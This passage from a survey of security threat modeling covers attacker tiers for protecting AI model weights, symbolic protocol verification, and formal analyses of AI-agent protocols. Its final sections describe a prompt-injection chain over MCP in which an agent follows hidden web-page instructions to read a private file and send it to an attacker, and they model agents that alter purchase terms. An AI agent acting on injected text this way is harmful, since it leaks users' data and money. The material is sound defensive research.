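- A second login step had stopped attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts.
- Staff had used 1,331 new sensors to detect and block 541 intrusion attempts.
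- Outside researchers, invited to look for flaws for 24 hours, had found three vulnerabilities in a public web server.

The new defenses clearly did something, because the city previously had none in those places. It's much less clear how much credit Center of Gravity deserves, since the study had no comparison group. A second login step is standard advice, and the same volunteers might have suggested it if someone had spent an hour asking them what worried them.

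Stevens and colleagues reply that the city had been following the official security standards and still hadn't taken these measures. This is decent evidence that the exercise as a whole helped, but it can't show that Center of Gravity works better than another framework, and it is only indirect evidence about STRIDE. The 541 blocked attempts would not all necessarily have become break-ins, though the city's lead engineer for the sensors said that any of them could have led to a successful attack or an outage.

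### Language models as threat modelers

Students missed most of a checklist they had in front of them, and software might fix that kind of failure. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested ThreMoLIA, a tool they had built around OpenAI's GPT-5, against Microsoft's threat modeling tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram. ThreMoLIA draws on STRIDE and other published lists, including MITRE's catalogs of attack techniques.

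Both tools analyzed two applications that contain deliberate flaws for security training. This avoids the main weakness of the student experiments because the tools are measured against flaws known to exist rather than against the checklist itself.

| Application and input | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a bank: diagram only | 63 | 46 | 35 |
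| VulnBank: with some documentation | 63 | 54 | – |
| VulnBank: with more documentation | 63 | 52 | – |
| VulnBank: last two results merged | 63 | 58 | – |

At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws with merged results and 61 without merging, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support. Even without those, ThreMoLIA's best merged result covered 55 of the remaining 60 flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool.

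More seriously, the score had no penalty for false positives, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. Adamov and colleagues argue correctly that a threat can be valid even if it matches none of the planted flaws. But the score doesn't measure how much of the list is useless, which a developer who has to read it needs to know. The tool's own developers ran the test, and it relied on an expert to judge whether each threat matched a flaw. The two applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed both to reduce this risk, though a model might still recognize the design.

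Results from 5G mobile networks look much weaker. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight small open models descriptions of six threats and asked which STRIDE categories each belonged to, so the models didn't have to find any threats. Of the 36 possible pairings of threat and category, 14 were correct. The best setup in the single-answer test chose 11 of those 14 and seven wrong ones, for an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 69%.

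Selecting all six categories for every threat would have scored 56%. After a deduction for unusable answers, only three of the 26 setups beat that score. Extra training on security or telecommunications texts didn't reliably help.

These results are compatible with those for ThreMoLIA. The models had between one and eight billion parameters, which makes them far less capable than GPT-5. Sorting threats into categories is also partly a matter of opinion. The industry experts in the study by Tuma and colleagues disagreed too, especially about what counts as spoofing.

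Even a capable model may miss threats if it relies on an outdated list. To examine the lists, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods designed for systems that contain AI to a small company's software, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with the security group OWASP's list of ten major risks for such software, nine of which applied in this case.

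A method built on STRIDE covered three of the nine. It missed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The other two methods covered four each. None of the three methods covered flaws in outside components or the risk of giving a model more power than it needs.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest, the only one of the three methods with its own software. They hadn't used any of the methods, so the ratings are first impressions. Some of the threats were new to them. One developer wrote of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

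## Ranking attackers by resources

An analyst has to write an attacker's profile before pruning an attack tree to fit that attacker, and an analyst using STRIDE may never write one. *Capability tiers* are ready-made profiles that group attackers by people, time, money, skill and access. With a published set of tiers, a company can say "our servers are secure against tier 3" instead of "our servers are secure", and outsiders can look up what tier 3 means. Choosing a tier fixes C, the class of attackers, in the general form of a security claim.

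### Five operational capacities

One detailed set of tiers comes from work on protecting AI models from theft. A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research institute, sorted attacks into five *operational capacities* (OCs):

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
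|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with some limited professional expertise in information security | several days | up to $1,000 | no existing infrastructure or access to the organization |
| OC2 | one, broadly capable in information security | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal cyber infrastructure, no existing access |
| OC3 | ten experienced information security professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major cyberattack infrastructure, no existing access |
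| OC3, insiders | an employee with much less money and expertise | – | – | significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100, experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | up to $1 billion | state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

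These are rough upper limits, and each tier includes the capabilities of those below it. The tiers classify operations rather than groups. A skilled gang that attacks at random counts as OC2, and the same government can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

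The OC4 budget of $10 million makes more sense for an agency that already owns its tools than for one that has to acquire them. Divided among 100 people for a year, it comes to $100,000 each, which leaves little for anything except salaries. RAND warns against measuring security by the full cost of an attack because attackers may already have the tools they need. Developing a way to take over computers through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but a state that has one can use it many times.

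### From tiers to defenses

To turn the tiers into requirements, RAND first listed 38 *attack vectors*, distinct ways an attacker can make progress toward obtaining the weights. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. RAND included most of them because they had been used in real attacks. Experts then helped score how feasible each vector is for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

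A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation using a given attack vector succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defenses. If the vector is a way to defeat a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defense. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other attacks.

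RAND also defined five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, one for each attacker tier. It first placed the defenses against each attack vector in the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that vector. For example, eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but more for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can skip defenses specific to those vectors. RAND then adjusted the levels with experts, because defenses interact and a good system needs a second layer in case the first fails.

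A security claim based on this ranking specifies a class of attackers but no ε, the largest acceptable chance of failure. RAND describes an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders. For SL5, which is meant to withstand the strongest states' highest-priority attacks, RAND uses the weaker phrase "could plausibly be claimed to thwart".

Even so, the levels give people a common scale. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working toward SL5, estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. This was a personal impression, but listeners could look up the defenses it implied.

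### A planted employee

In July 2026, RAND extended the method to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These are harder to protect than weights because a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 attack vectors, including six new ones such as shoulder surfing and drawing secrets out of employees in casual conversation.

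They describe the other 38 as inherited, but the two lists don't match exactly. The later one omits password guessing and has separate entries for seduction and for leaks through AI coding assistants. The increase from 38 to 44 therefore doesn't measure how much the threat has grown, since analysts can split or merge vectors as they like.

One vector on both lists is *candidate placement*. An intelligence agency trains somebody, helps that person become a strong applicant, and waits for the company to hire its spy. The defenses build up level by level:

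- Level 2: teams share sensitive research only with people who need it.
- Level 3: the company screens new hires, monitors behavior for anomalies, and divides its secrets into formal compartments with lists of who may enter each.
- Level 4: cryptography separates the compartments, and the most sensitive secrets require two people to be present.
- Level 5: staff with access need a government clearance or something equivalent, and nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

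Dividing research into compartments limits what a spy can take if screening fails. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that detecting a planted employee will still be difficult, but that the spy will reach only one area of research. If the attacker wants the complete recipe for a model, compartments turn an OR node in the attack tree into an AND node, because the agency now needs a spy in every compartment that holds part of the recipe. If there are five such compartments and each attempt to place a spy works 30% of the time, the chance that five independent attempts all succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the attacker wants a single valuable trick that fits in a few lines of code, one spy in the right compartment is still enough.

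These defenses are expensive. Level 5 could involve living quarters on site and a ban on working remotely with the protected secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each company to decide which secrets justify the expense. A company may choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

### How much the ratings prove

Twenty experts contributed to the 2026 report, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. They gave yes-or-no ratings of each vector's feasibility and the potential for defending against it, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews.

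The researchers then calculated *gap scores* by comparing the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defenses. For instance, if a tier scored 4 at bribing staff and the matching level's defenses scored 2, that level would probably need strengthening. The researchers drew on the gap scores, written sources and further rounds of comments to set the final levels.

Yes-or-no ratings lose information, because an even split could mean either that every expert thinks an attack is borderline or that half are sure it works and half are sure it doesn't. The second kind does occur. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. On questions like this, the scores depend partly on whom the researchers invited.

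The 32 experts interviewed for the 2024 study agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason to ask experts instead of counting known incidents, but it also means that outsiders can't check their answers about the top tiers. The ratings for the lower tiers look like reasonable evidence because anybody can compare them with a long public record of break-ins, while the ratings for OC5 are closer to informed opinion.

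Testing the finished claim is harder still. After a break-in, a company that advertised SL3 can say that the attacker must have been OC4, and server logs don't record the attacker's resources. A company can avoid this problem by hiring a team with known resources to attack it. Ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million are, by definition, an OC3 operation, so if they reach the weights, the company can't claim they were OC4. No company can commission an OC5 test in this way, but RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes attacks by a well-funded outside team with access to the company's designs and code.

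### Other scales

*Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating security products, assigns points to attacks instead of describing attackers. An evaluator adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. Here is how an evaluator might score an invented attack on a network encryption device under the standard's general method:

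| Factor | What the attack requires | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | one expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | sensitive design documents | 7 |
| Access | moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | specialized | 4 |
| Total | | 25 |

A total of 0 to 9 means the attack requires "basic" potential, 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate" and 20 to 24 "high". Anything from 25 up is beyond high, so this attack, at 25, would not stop the device from passing at the most demanding level. But seven of those points are for getting the design documents, so for an engineer who already has them the total is 18, which is moderate.

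*IEC 62443*, a series of standards for industrial control systems such as those in power plants, has four security levels. The first covers casual or accidental violations. The other three cover deliberate attackers with increasing means, resources, skills and motivation. Including motivation makes a level harder to test, for the reason Herley gave. Operators can set a separate level for each of seven kinds of requirement, so they can demand more protection for the integrity of their controls than for the secrecy of their data.

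In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, ranked attackers mainly by how they obtain vulnerabilities. Attackers in its two lowest tiers use flaws that are already known. Those in the middle two find new ones, and those in the top two can create flaws, for example by tampering with products before the customer receives them. These tiers reveal less about budgets than RAND's, but a defender can infer from them that installing updates promptly does a lot against the bottom two tiers and little against the top two.

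### Money and access

RAND's OC3 includes both a criminal syndicate with ten professionals, $1 million and no access, and a disgruntled employee with access but few other resources. Each can do things the other can't, so their resources alone don't determine which should rank higher. RAND groups them because robust defenses against each require a comparable investment, which means the ranking at this level measures the defender's costs.

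Grouping the syndicate and the employee in one tier affects both the scores and the defenses. Each score represents whichever member of the tier is best at that attack, so the OC3 scores combine the syndicate's hacking with the employee's access. A syndicate that had recruited an employee would have both, and would be more dangerous than either alone. The SL3 benchmark likewise includes every measure needed against either one. This errs on the side of safety, but a company that worries about only one of them will pay for some defenses it doesn't need.

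Less cautious companies could misread the scale in the other direction. A manager might assume that a system built to stop professional hackers with $10,000 will also stop an employee with no budget at all. SL2 excludes insiders, though, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. (Thiergart would extend the word "insider" to AI models themselves.)

Separate ratings for resources and access would describe these attackers better. The syndicate would rate high on resources and low on access, the employee would be the reverse, and a company could state which combinations it defends against. But the levels would no longer form a single ranking, which is much of their appeal to policymakers who want to match stronger models with stronger security. RAND acknowledges the simplification and tells readers to adapt the tiers to the operations they expect.

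### When AI agents do the work

Attacker tiers defined by headcount and budget also depend on what those resources can buy. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools were faster and searched more exhaustively than people working without them, and they cost little to run at scale.

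Only three weeks earlier, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin had written that experts were seeing a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no corresponding rise in their exploitation.

The NCSC also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That may mean the tiers haven't moved, but a company's risk can rise steeply even if every RAND score stays the same, because each score is for a single operation and cheaper attacks mean more operations. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 63% of the time.

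This matters most for simple mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. Many such mistakes used to be harmless because nobody found them. The NCSC now warns that a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, "can be found in minutes".

AI can also increase what a single operation can do. Thiergart mentions that somebody used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux. On the Defense Science Board's scale, the ability to find new flaws separates the middle tiers from the bottom ones. By December 2026 the NCSC was writing of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*.

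RAND's definitions can account for AI-assisted attackers because they cover operations "comparable to" those of a given number of people. If a hobbyist's AI agents can do the work of ten professionals with $1 million, the hobbyist's attack is an OC3 operation. The list of examples that places hobbyists in OC1 would then be outdated. A company that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers should check whether lone hackers are still OC2.

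How far they have moved is uncertain, because the NCSC's warnings don't include a price per attack. Suppose AI made every part of an attack ten times cheaper. An operation that used to cost $1 million would cost $100,000, still ten times the OC2 budget. A hundredfold drop would bring it within that budget.

The drop is probably not the same for every vector. Software can search for forgotten passwords around the clock, but placing a spy in a research team still takes a person who can get hired. The NCSC also found the new tools easy to detect, which hinders a thief who needs months inside a network, though it expects that later tools may be harder to detect. For now, a lone attacker with AI agents may match a syndicate at finding flaws but remain an amateur at bribery or stealth. A defender can allow for this by rating such an attacker separately on each vector and recording the date of each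 rating.

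## The attacker who controls the network (Dolev–Yao)

RAND's tiers describe attackers by their resources. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao instead described an attacker by a list of permitted moves, regardless of the resources those moves would require. Their model became the usual way to analyze *protocols*, the fixed sequences of messages that computers exchange to prove their identities or agree on a key.

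The Dolev–Yao attacker reads everything on the network and can block, replay, reorder, change and invent messages. Micciancio writes in *The Dolev-Yao model* that "the adversary IS the network". The attacker can also be an ordinary user of the system, with a key pair that other users accept.

The model assumes perfect cryptography, so nobody can guess a key or a random number, or decrypt a message without the right key. It represents messages as *terms*, expressions such as {M}k for "M encrypted with key k", rather than as strings of bits. In *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, Cortier and Kremer (2014) describe an attacker who has unlimited computing power but can handle messages only according to fixed rules. In the general form of a security claim, C contains every attacker who follows the rules, and ε is zero because the rules don't allow an attacker to succeed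 by guessing.

Proofs in this model cover secrecy and *authentication*, which means roughly that if Bob thinks he has completed a run of the protocol with Alice, Alice did take part in a run with Bob. They don't guarantee that the protocol finishes, because an attacker who can delete every message can always prevent that.

### Deriving a secret

Moran (2026), in *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model*, sets out the standard rules for pairing and encryption:

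| If the attacker has | the attacker can derive |
|---|---|
| M and N | the pair (M, N) |
| the pair (M, N) | M and N |
| M and a symmetric key k | {M}k |
| {M}k and k | M |
| M and a public key p | {M}p |
| {M}p and the private key matching p | M |

Suppose the attacker is a user named Charlie with public key c, who has recorded the messages {(k, n)}c and {s}k. Charlie wants s and can get it in three steps:

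1. Decrypt the first message with Charlie's private key, which gives the pair (k, n).
2. Split the pair, which gives k.
3. Decrypt the second message with k, which gives s.

If the first message had been encrypted for somebody else, no amount of pairing and re-encrypting the two recordings would have let Charlie open either. This is a small proof that s is safe from someone who only listens. Paulson (2001), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, describes the attacker in the same two stages. The attacker first takes past messages apart as far as the available keys allow, then builds new messages from the pieces.

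An active attacker can also get honest users to decrypt messages for them. In one of Micciancio's examples, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with Bob's public key, and Bob confirms receipt by sending it back encrypted with the sender's public key. Charlie intercepts Alice's message and sends it to Bob as Charlie's own. Bob decrypts it and sends the secret back encrypted with Charlie's public key, so Charlie can read it.

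Alice can prevent this by putting her name inside the encryption, so that Bob knows whom to answer. Adding a second layer of encryption makes the protocol insecure, though it might seem even safer. In this version, Alice encrypts the secret for Bob, adds her name, and encrypts the result for Bob again, and Bob replies in the same form. Charlie intercepts Bob's reply to Alice, adds Charlie's name, encrypts the result for Alice, and sends it to her as the start of a new run. Following the protocol, Alice removes two layers of encryption and returns the contents to Charlie. Charlie now has the secret under a single layer, and gets Alice to remove that layer in another run.

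### Needham–Schroeder and Lowe's attack

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity. Each person contributes a *nonce*, a fresh random number that nobody can guess. Here Na is Alice's nonce and Nb is Bob's:

| Message | From | To | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob | Na, Alice | Bob |
| 2 | Bob | Alice | Na, Nb | Alice |
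| 3 | Alice | Bob | Nb | Bob |

Only Bob can decrypt message 1, so when Na comes back, Alice knows that Bob is there. Bob likewise knows that Alice is there when Nb comes back, because only she can decrypt message 2. They could then compute a shared key from the two nonces.

In 1996 Gavin Lowe found an attack with a *model checker*, a program that searches through the possible states of a system. It starts when Alice contacts Charlie, who is a legitimate user but dishonest:

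| Step | What happens | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice starts a run with Charlie | Na, Alice | Charlie |
| 2 | Charlie, posing as Alice, starts a run with Bob | Na, Alice | Bob |
| 3 | Bob answers, and Charlie passes the answer on to Alice unopened | Na, Nb | Alice |
| 4 | Alice takes this for Charlie's answer and replies | Nb | Charlie |
| 5 | Charlie, still posing as Alice, replies to Bob | Nb | Bob |

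Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice, and Charlie knows both nonces. Alice opened Bob's message from step 3, which Charlie couldn't open himself, and sent Bob's nonce to Charlie.

Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to message 2, alongside Na and Nb. When Charlie passes the message on, Alice expects Charlie's name, sees Bob's, and stops. Charlie can't change the name without decrypting the message, and he can't write a new one because he doesn't know Nb.

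Paulson's *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* gives a different account of Lowe's attack from the usual one, in which a broken protocol went unnoticed for eighteen years. Paulson knew Needham, who was "jolly annoyed" by the attack. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who could sit on every communication path and copy, alter, replay or forge messages. But it offered its services to "principals that choose to communicate securely", and the intruder was not one of them. Lowe's attack requires Alice to start a run with the attacker, so an outsider can't carry it out.

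So the protocol did what its designers claimed but failed against an adversary model that Dolev and Yao published later. The later model has the larger class C because it includes insiders as well as outsiders. It is also the right model for most networks today. A web browser constantly opens connections to strangers, and its users can't guarantee that all of them are honest. Needham could fairly object to the word "attack", but anyone running his protocol on an open network still needed Lowe's repair.

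### Checking protocols by machine

Protocols like this one are short, but an attacker can interleave any number of runs, and people easily miss some of the combinations. Two widely used tools, ProVerif and Tamarin, search them automatically. ProVerif translates the protocol and the attacker into logical clauses of the form "if the attacker knows X and Y, the attacker knows Z" and works out what follows from them. In Tamarin, the user writes each step of the protocol as a rule that consumes some facts and produces others, then states a property such as "the attacker never learns the session key". Tamarin looks for either a proof of the property or a sequence of steps that violates it.

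No program can decide for every protocol whether a secret is safe from this attacker. A server could accept an encrypted description of a computer's memory, compute what the memory would contain one step later, and return the result encrypted. An attacker who keeps sending the replies back can carry out any computation, one step per session. If the server reveals a secret when the computation stops, then deciding whether the secret is safe means deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

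Dolev and Yao avoided this problem by allowing only a narrow class of two-party protocols with few operations. Micciancio shows that any attack on such a protocol also works with three people, two honest and one dishonest. He also shows that a program can decide security in time proportional to the cube of the protocol's length. For richer protocols, analysts can limit the number of sessions, which makes secrecy decidable again, but the proof then covers only attacks that fit within the limit. Lowe's attack needs two overlapping sessions, so a check of a single session between Alice and Bob would miss it. ProVerif and Tamarin do not limit the number of sessions, but they may never finish.

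In practice they finish often enough to be useful. Cortier and Kremer report three results from symbolic analysis of deployed systems:

- Armando and colleagues found in 2008 that a dishonest service using Google's single sign-on could impersonate its users at other services. Google's flaw therefore needed a dishonest insider, as Lowe's attack does.
- Basin and colleagues found flaws in ISO/IEC 9798, an international standard for authentication, and the standard now includes their repairs.
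- Bortolozzo and colleagues found new attacks on more than ten commercial security tokens, small devices that store keys.

*AutoTam* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2026) reports that researchers have also used Tamarin to analyze TLS, which protects web traffic, and the EMV standard for payment cards.

The main obstacle is that few people can write the models. *MASTA* (2026) uses language-model agents to turn a description of a protocol into a Tamarin model, with one agent reading Tamarin's output and assigning fixes. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to guide the proof search. Tamarin checks only the model it receives, so somebody still has to confirm that the model matches the protocol. Wilson and colleagues reduce the risk of a mismatch by generating the model from the program itself. They wrote a version of WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, that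 works with existing software. They then proved security properties of the model generated from it, and proved that such properties carry over to the program under the usual assumption of perfect cryptography.

### What a symbolic proof leaves out

Backes and Schunter (2006), in *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*, object that a symbolic proof covers only the abilities someone thought to give the attacker. Their example is P1, a protocol for a shopping program that travels from shop to shop collecting offers. Each shop signs its offer together with the next shop's name and a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the previous offer. These links are meant to stop a dishonest shop from replacing earlier offers without the customer noticing. A researcher used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that they do.

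P1 is easy to break, and the attack always works. The dishonest shop sends its own shopping program, carrying the first part of the customer's chain of offers, to a shop that has already made an offer. That shop signs a new offer, as it would for any customer. The dishonest shop repeats this until it likes the results, then replaces the old offers in the customer's chain with the new ones.

Backes and Schunter call this a cryptographic attack in their abstract, but it breaks no cipher and forges no signature. The proof missed it because the attacker in its model could not collect signatures through a second shopping program. They concede that one more attacker rule would have exposed the problem. P1 is therefore weak evidence against symbolic models in general, since model checkers found Lowe's attack, which also relies on a second run. But it shows that the claim "proved secure in a Dolev–Yao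 model" is incomplete without the attacker's rules.

The description of the protocol can be incomplete too. Paulson once verified a model of a protocol that hid keys with exclusive-or, an operation on bits, to get around American export controls on encryption. He had no way to reason about exclusive-or, so his model used ordinary encryption instead. Applying the same value twice with exclusive-or cancels it out, which doesn't happen with the model's encryption. The real protocol turned out to be "absolutely broken", because a single cheating participant could obtain every key distributed in that run.

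WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks, had a different gap. Its handshake has four messages, and a laptop starts using the new key after the third. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker can block the fourth message, which makes the access point resend the third. A vulnerable laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter. The key and counter determine the stream of bits that encrypts each packet, so the laptop reuses parts of the stream. An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can then read another that was encrypted with the same part.

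Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret, and the attack never reveals the key. But the proofs didn't cover how often a device may install the key. In the general form, the mistake was in the game G, not in the attacker's abilities, because blocking and replaying messages are ordinary Dolev–Yao moves.

### From symbols to bits

With real encryption, an attacker may also be able to change some bits of a ciphertext and produce a related message without knowing the key, which no rule in the table above allows. Cryptographers therefore use *computational* models, in which messages are strings of bits and the attacker can be any program that runs in reasonable time. Proofs in these models cover more attacks but are much harder to automate.

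*Computational soundness* theorems state when a symbolic proof also holds for real cryptography. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (2008), Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner defined an ideal and a real library of cryptographic operations, and proved that essentially anything an attacker can do to the real library can also be done to the ideal one. A protocol proved secure with the ideal library is therefore secure with the real one, except with negligible probability. They used this result to prove Lowe's repaired protocol secure against active attackers.

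The theorem requires ciphertexts to carry tags and encryption to resist attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Backes and colleagues cite a proof that weaker encryption, which protects only against attackers who choose messages to encrypt, isn't enough for the repaired protocol. Older symbolic proofs don't carry over automatically, because the ideal library differs from the usual Dolev–Yao model. Backes and colleagues later showed that common symbolic models of hashing and exclusive-or can't be proved sound in general, which fits Paulson's experience.

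Backes and colleagues also wrote that nobody had broken a symbolically proved protocol built from standard, provably secure cryptography. The attack on P1 works with any signature scheme, so P1 looks like a counterexample unless one says that its proof was about the wrong protocol. A soundness theorem wouldn't have prevented that mistake or the one in WPA2. Such a theorem justifies replacing bits with symbols, but the analyst still has to describe the protocol and its goals correctly.

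Another approach is to state what the attacker *cannot* do, such as tell two ciphertexts apart, and allow everything else, instead of listing the attacker's abilities. The proof assistant Squirrel works this way, as Barthe (2026) explains in *Formalization of Security*. Analysts then can't forget to list an ability, but a false assumption about what is impossible would still invalidate the proof.

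### An attacker who learns a little at a time

In the standard model, the attacker either knows a key or knows nothing about it. Real attackers can also learn about a key gradually, by measuring how long a computer takes to use it or how much power the computer draws. Moran extends the model to cover this leakage. Each measurement rules out some possible keys, and the attacker can use the key once few enough possibilities remain.

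Moran gives the example of leakage that shrinks a search from 2¹²⁸ keys to about 2⁵⁰. An attacker limited to 10¹⁴ guesses would go from having essentially no chance to succeeding about 9% of the time.

Moran tested the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol with and without leakage. Without leakage, the authentication check explored 127,742 states and found no error. With leakage, the attacker needed only two measurements to forge the third message, so Bob completed a run in which Alice had not taken part. Bob's nonce also stopped being secret. Models of four other protocols also passed the check without leakage and failed once the attacker could accumulate measurements.

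These results show that the method can express gradual leakage, but they don't measure how much any real device leaks. Experts set the amount of leakage and the threshold at which the attacker succeeds, and a protocol will fail if those settings let the attacker learn its secrets. Moran suggests taking the values from hardware measurements instead. The checks also covered a limited number of sessions.

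### AI agents that pay and delegate

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a participant that holds valid credentials but may not do what its user wants. The paper uses Tamarin to study four protocols that let AI agents buy things for people: x402, MPP, ACP and AP2. The attacker controls the network as usual, but the agent may also choose the wrong service, change the terms of a purchase, or repeat a request. The model allows these actions whatever their cause. The cause could be prompt injection or a reasoning error, and the protocol should limit the damage in either case.

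They examined 86 cases, of which 46 were already known or served to calibrate the method. The other 40 were new inconsistencies, including these:

- In AP2, a user can authorize payments to a particular merchant. If the merchant's ID is blank, the software compares names and websites instead, so a different merchant with the same name and website passes the check.
- In MPP, a server can record a charge and then lose its reply. If the agent tries again, the server may record the charge twice, although no single step breaks the rules.

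For each problem, Jiang and colleagues changed one part of the model and used Tamarin to prove that the repaired version satisfied the property while still allowing normal purchases. All 13 new x402 findings were reproducible in Coinbase's software, and five were reproducible in all three implementations tested. The evidence for the other findings varies. For example, the MPP double charge exists only in the model, because the software they examined doesn't include the relevant feature. They warn against reading the 40 findings as 40 demonstrated vulnerabilities in live systems.

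Protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other raise the further problem that text can act as a command. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, add three abilities to the Dolev–Yao attacker:

- prompt injection, in this case through a tool's output
- capability inflation: forging or exaggerating the description of what a tool or agent may do
- delegation amplification: passing on more authority than the attacker received

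*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five protocols against this attacker.

 

Zheng and colleagues ran 55 checks, 11 for each protocol. Ten passed, ten didn't apply or went unchecked, and 35 failed. Twelve of the failures also occurred in tests of real software. One failure involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to tools. Its specification requires servers to sanitize what tools return, but the official software didn't, and five test injections passed through unchanged.

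They also modeled eight pairs of protocols working together, and 30 of 43 security requirements failed. In the attack that motivated this work, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page with hidden instructions. The agent follows them, using a second server to read a private file and then the first server to send the contents to the attacker. Each server does its normal job, and neither is responsible for preventing the combined attack.

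The totals depend heavily on the list of checks, which the researchers wrote themselves. Many failures mean that a specification doesn't require some protection, such as a complete audit log, and only failures of an explicit "must" count as violations of the protocol. The models are also small, with at most 12 operations. That is enough to show that an attack exists, but a passed check doesn't rule out longer attacks. The rule for prompt injection deliberately assumes that injected text can steer the agent whenever it reaches the model, although a real language model follows such instructions only some of the time. A failed check therefore shows that the protocol wouldn't stop a successful injection, but not how often injections would succeed.

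## Levels of attack on encryption

A Dolev–Yao proof takes perfect encryption for granted. Cryptographers who design real encryption have to say which attackers it resists, and they do this by listing what the attacker gets to see or ask for:

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext only | intercepted ciphertexts |
| Known plaintext | also the plaintexts of some of them |
| Chosen plaintext (CPA) | ciphertexts of any plaintexts the attacker picks |
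| Chosen ciphertext, non-adaptive (CCA1) | also a decryption oracle, until the target ciphertext arrives |
| Chosen ciphertext, adaptive (CCA2) | the same oracle afterwards too, for everything except the target |

An *oracle* is a service the attacker can query, here one that decrypts whatever the attacker submits. CCA1 is nicknamed the "lunchtime attack", after an intruder who uses a colleague's computer over lunch and has to leave before the target message arrives.

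### Wartime cases

Simple substitution ciphers, which replace each letter with a fixed substitute, fail against the lowest level of attack. In the ninth century, al-Kindi explained how to break them by counting how often each symbol appears.

British codebreakers in the Second World War mostly worked with known plaintext. They guessed that a German message contained a stock phrase, such as the opening of a weather report, and called the guess a *crib*. The Enigma machine never encrypted a letter as itself, so they could rule out any position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext. For a 20-letter crib, this eliminates about 54% of the wrong positions.

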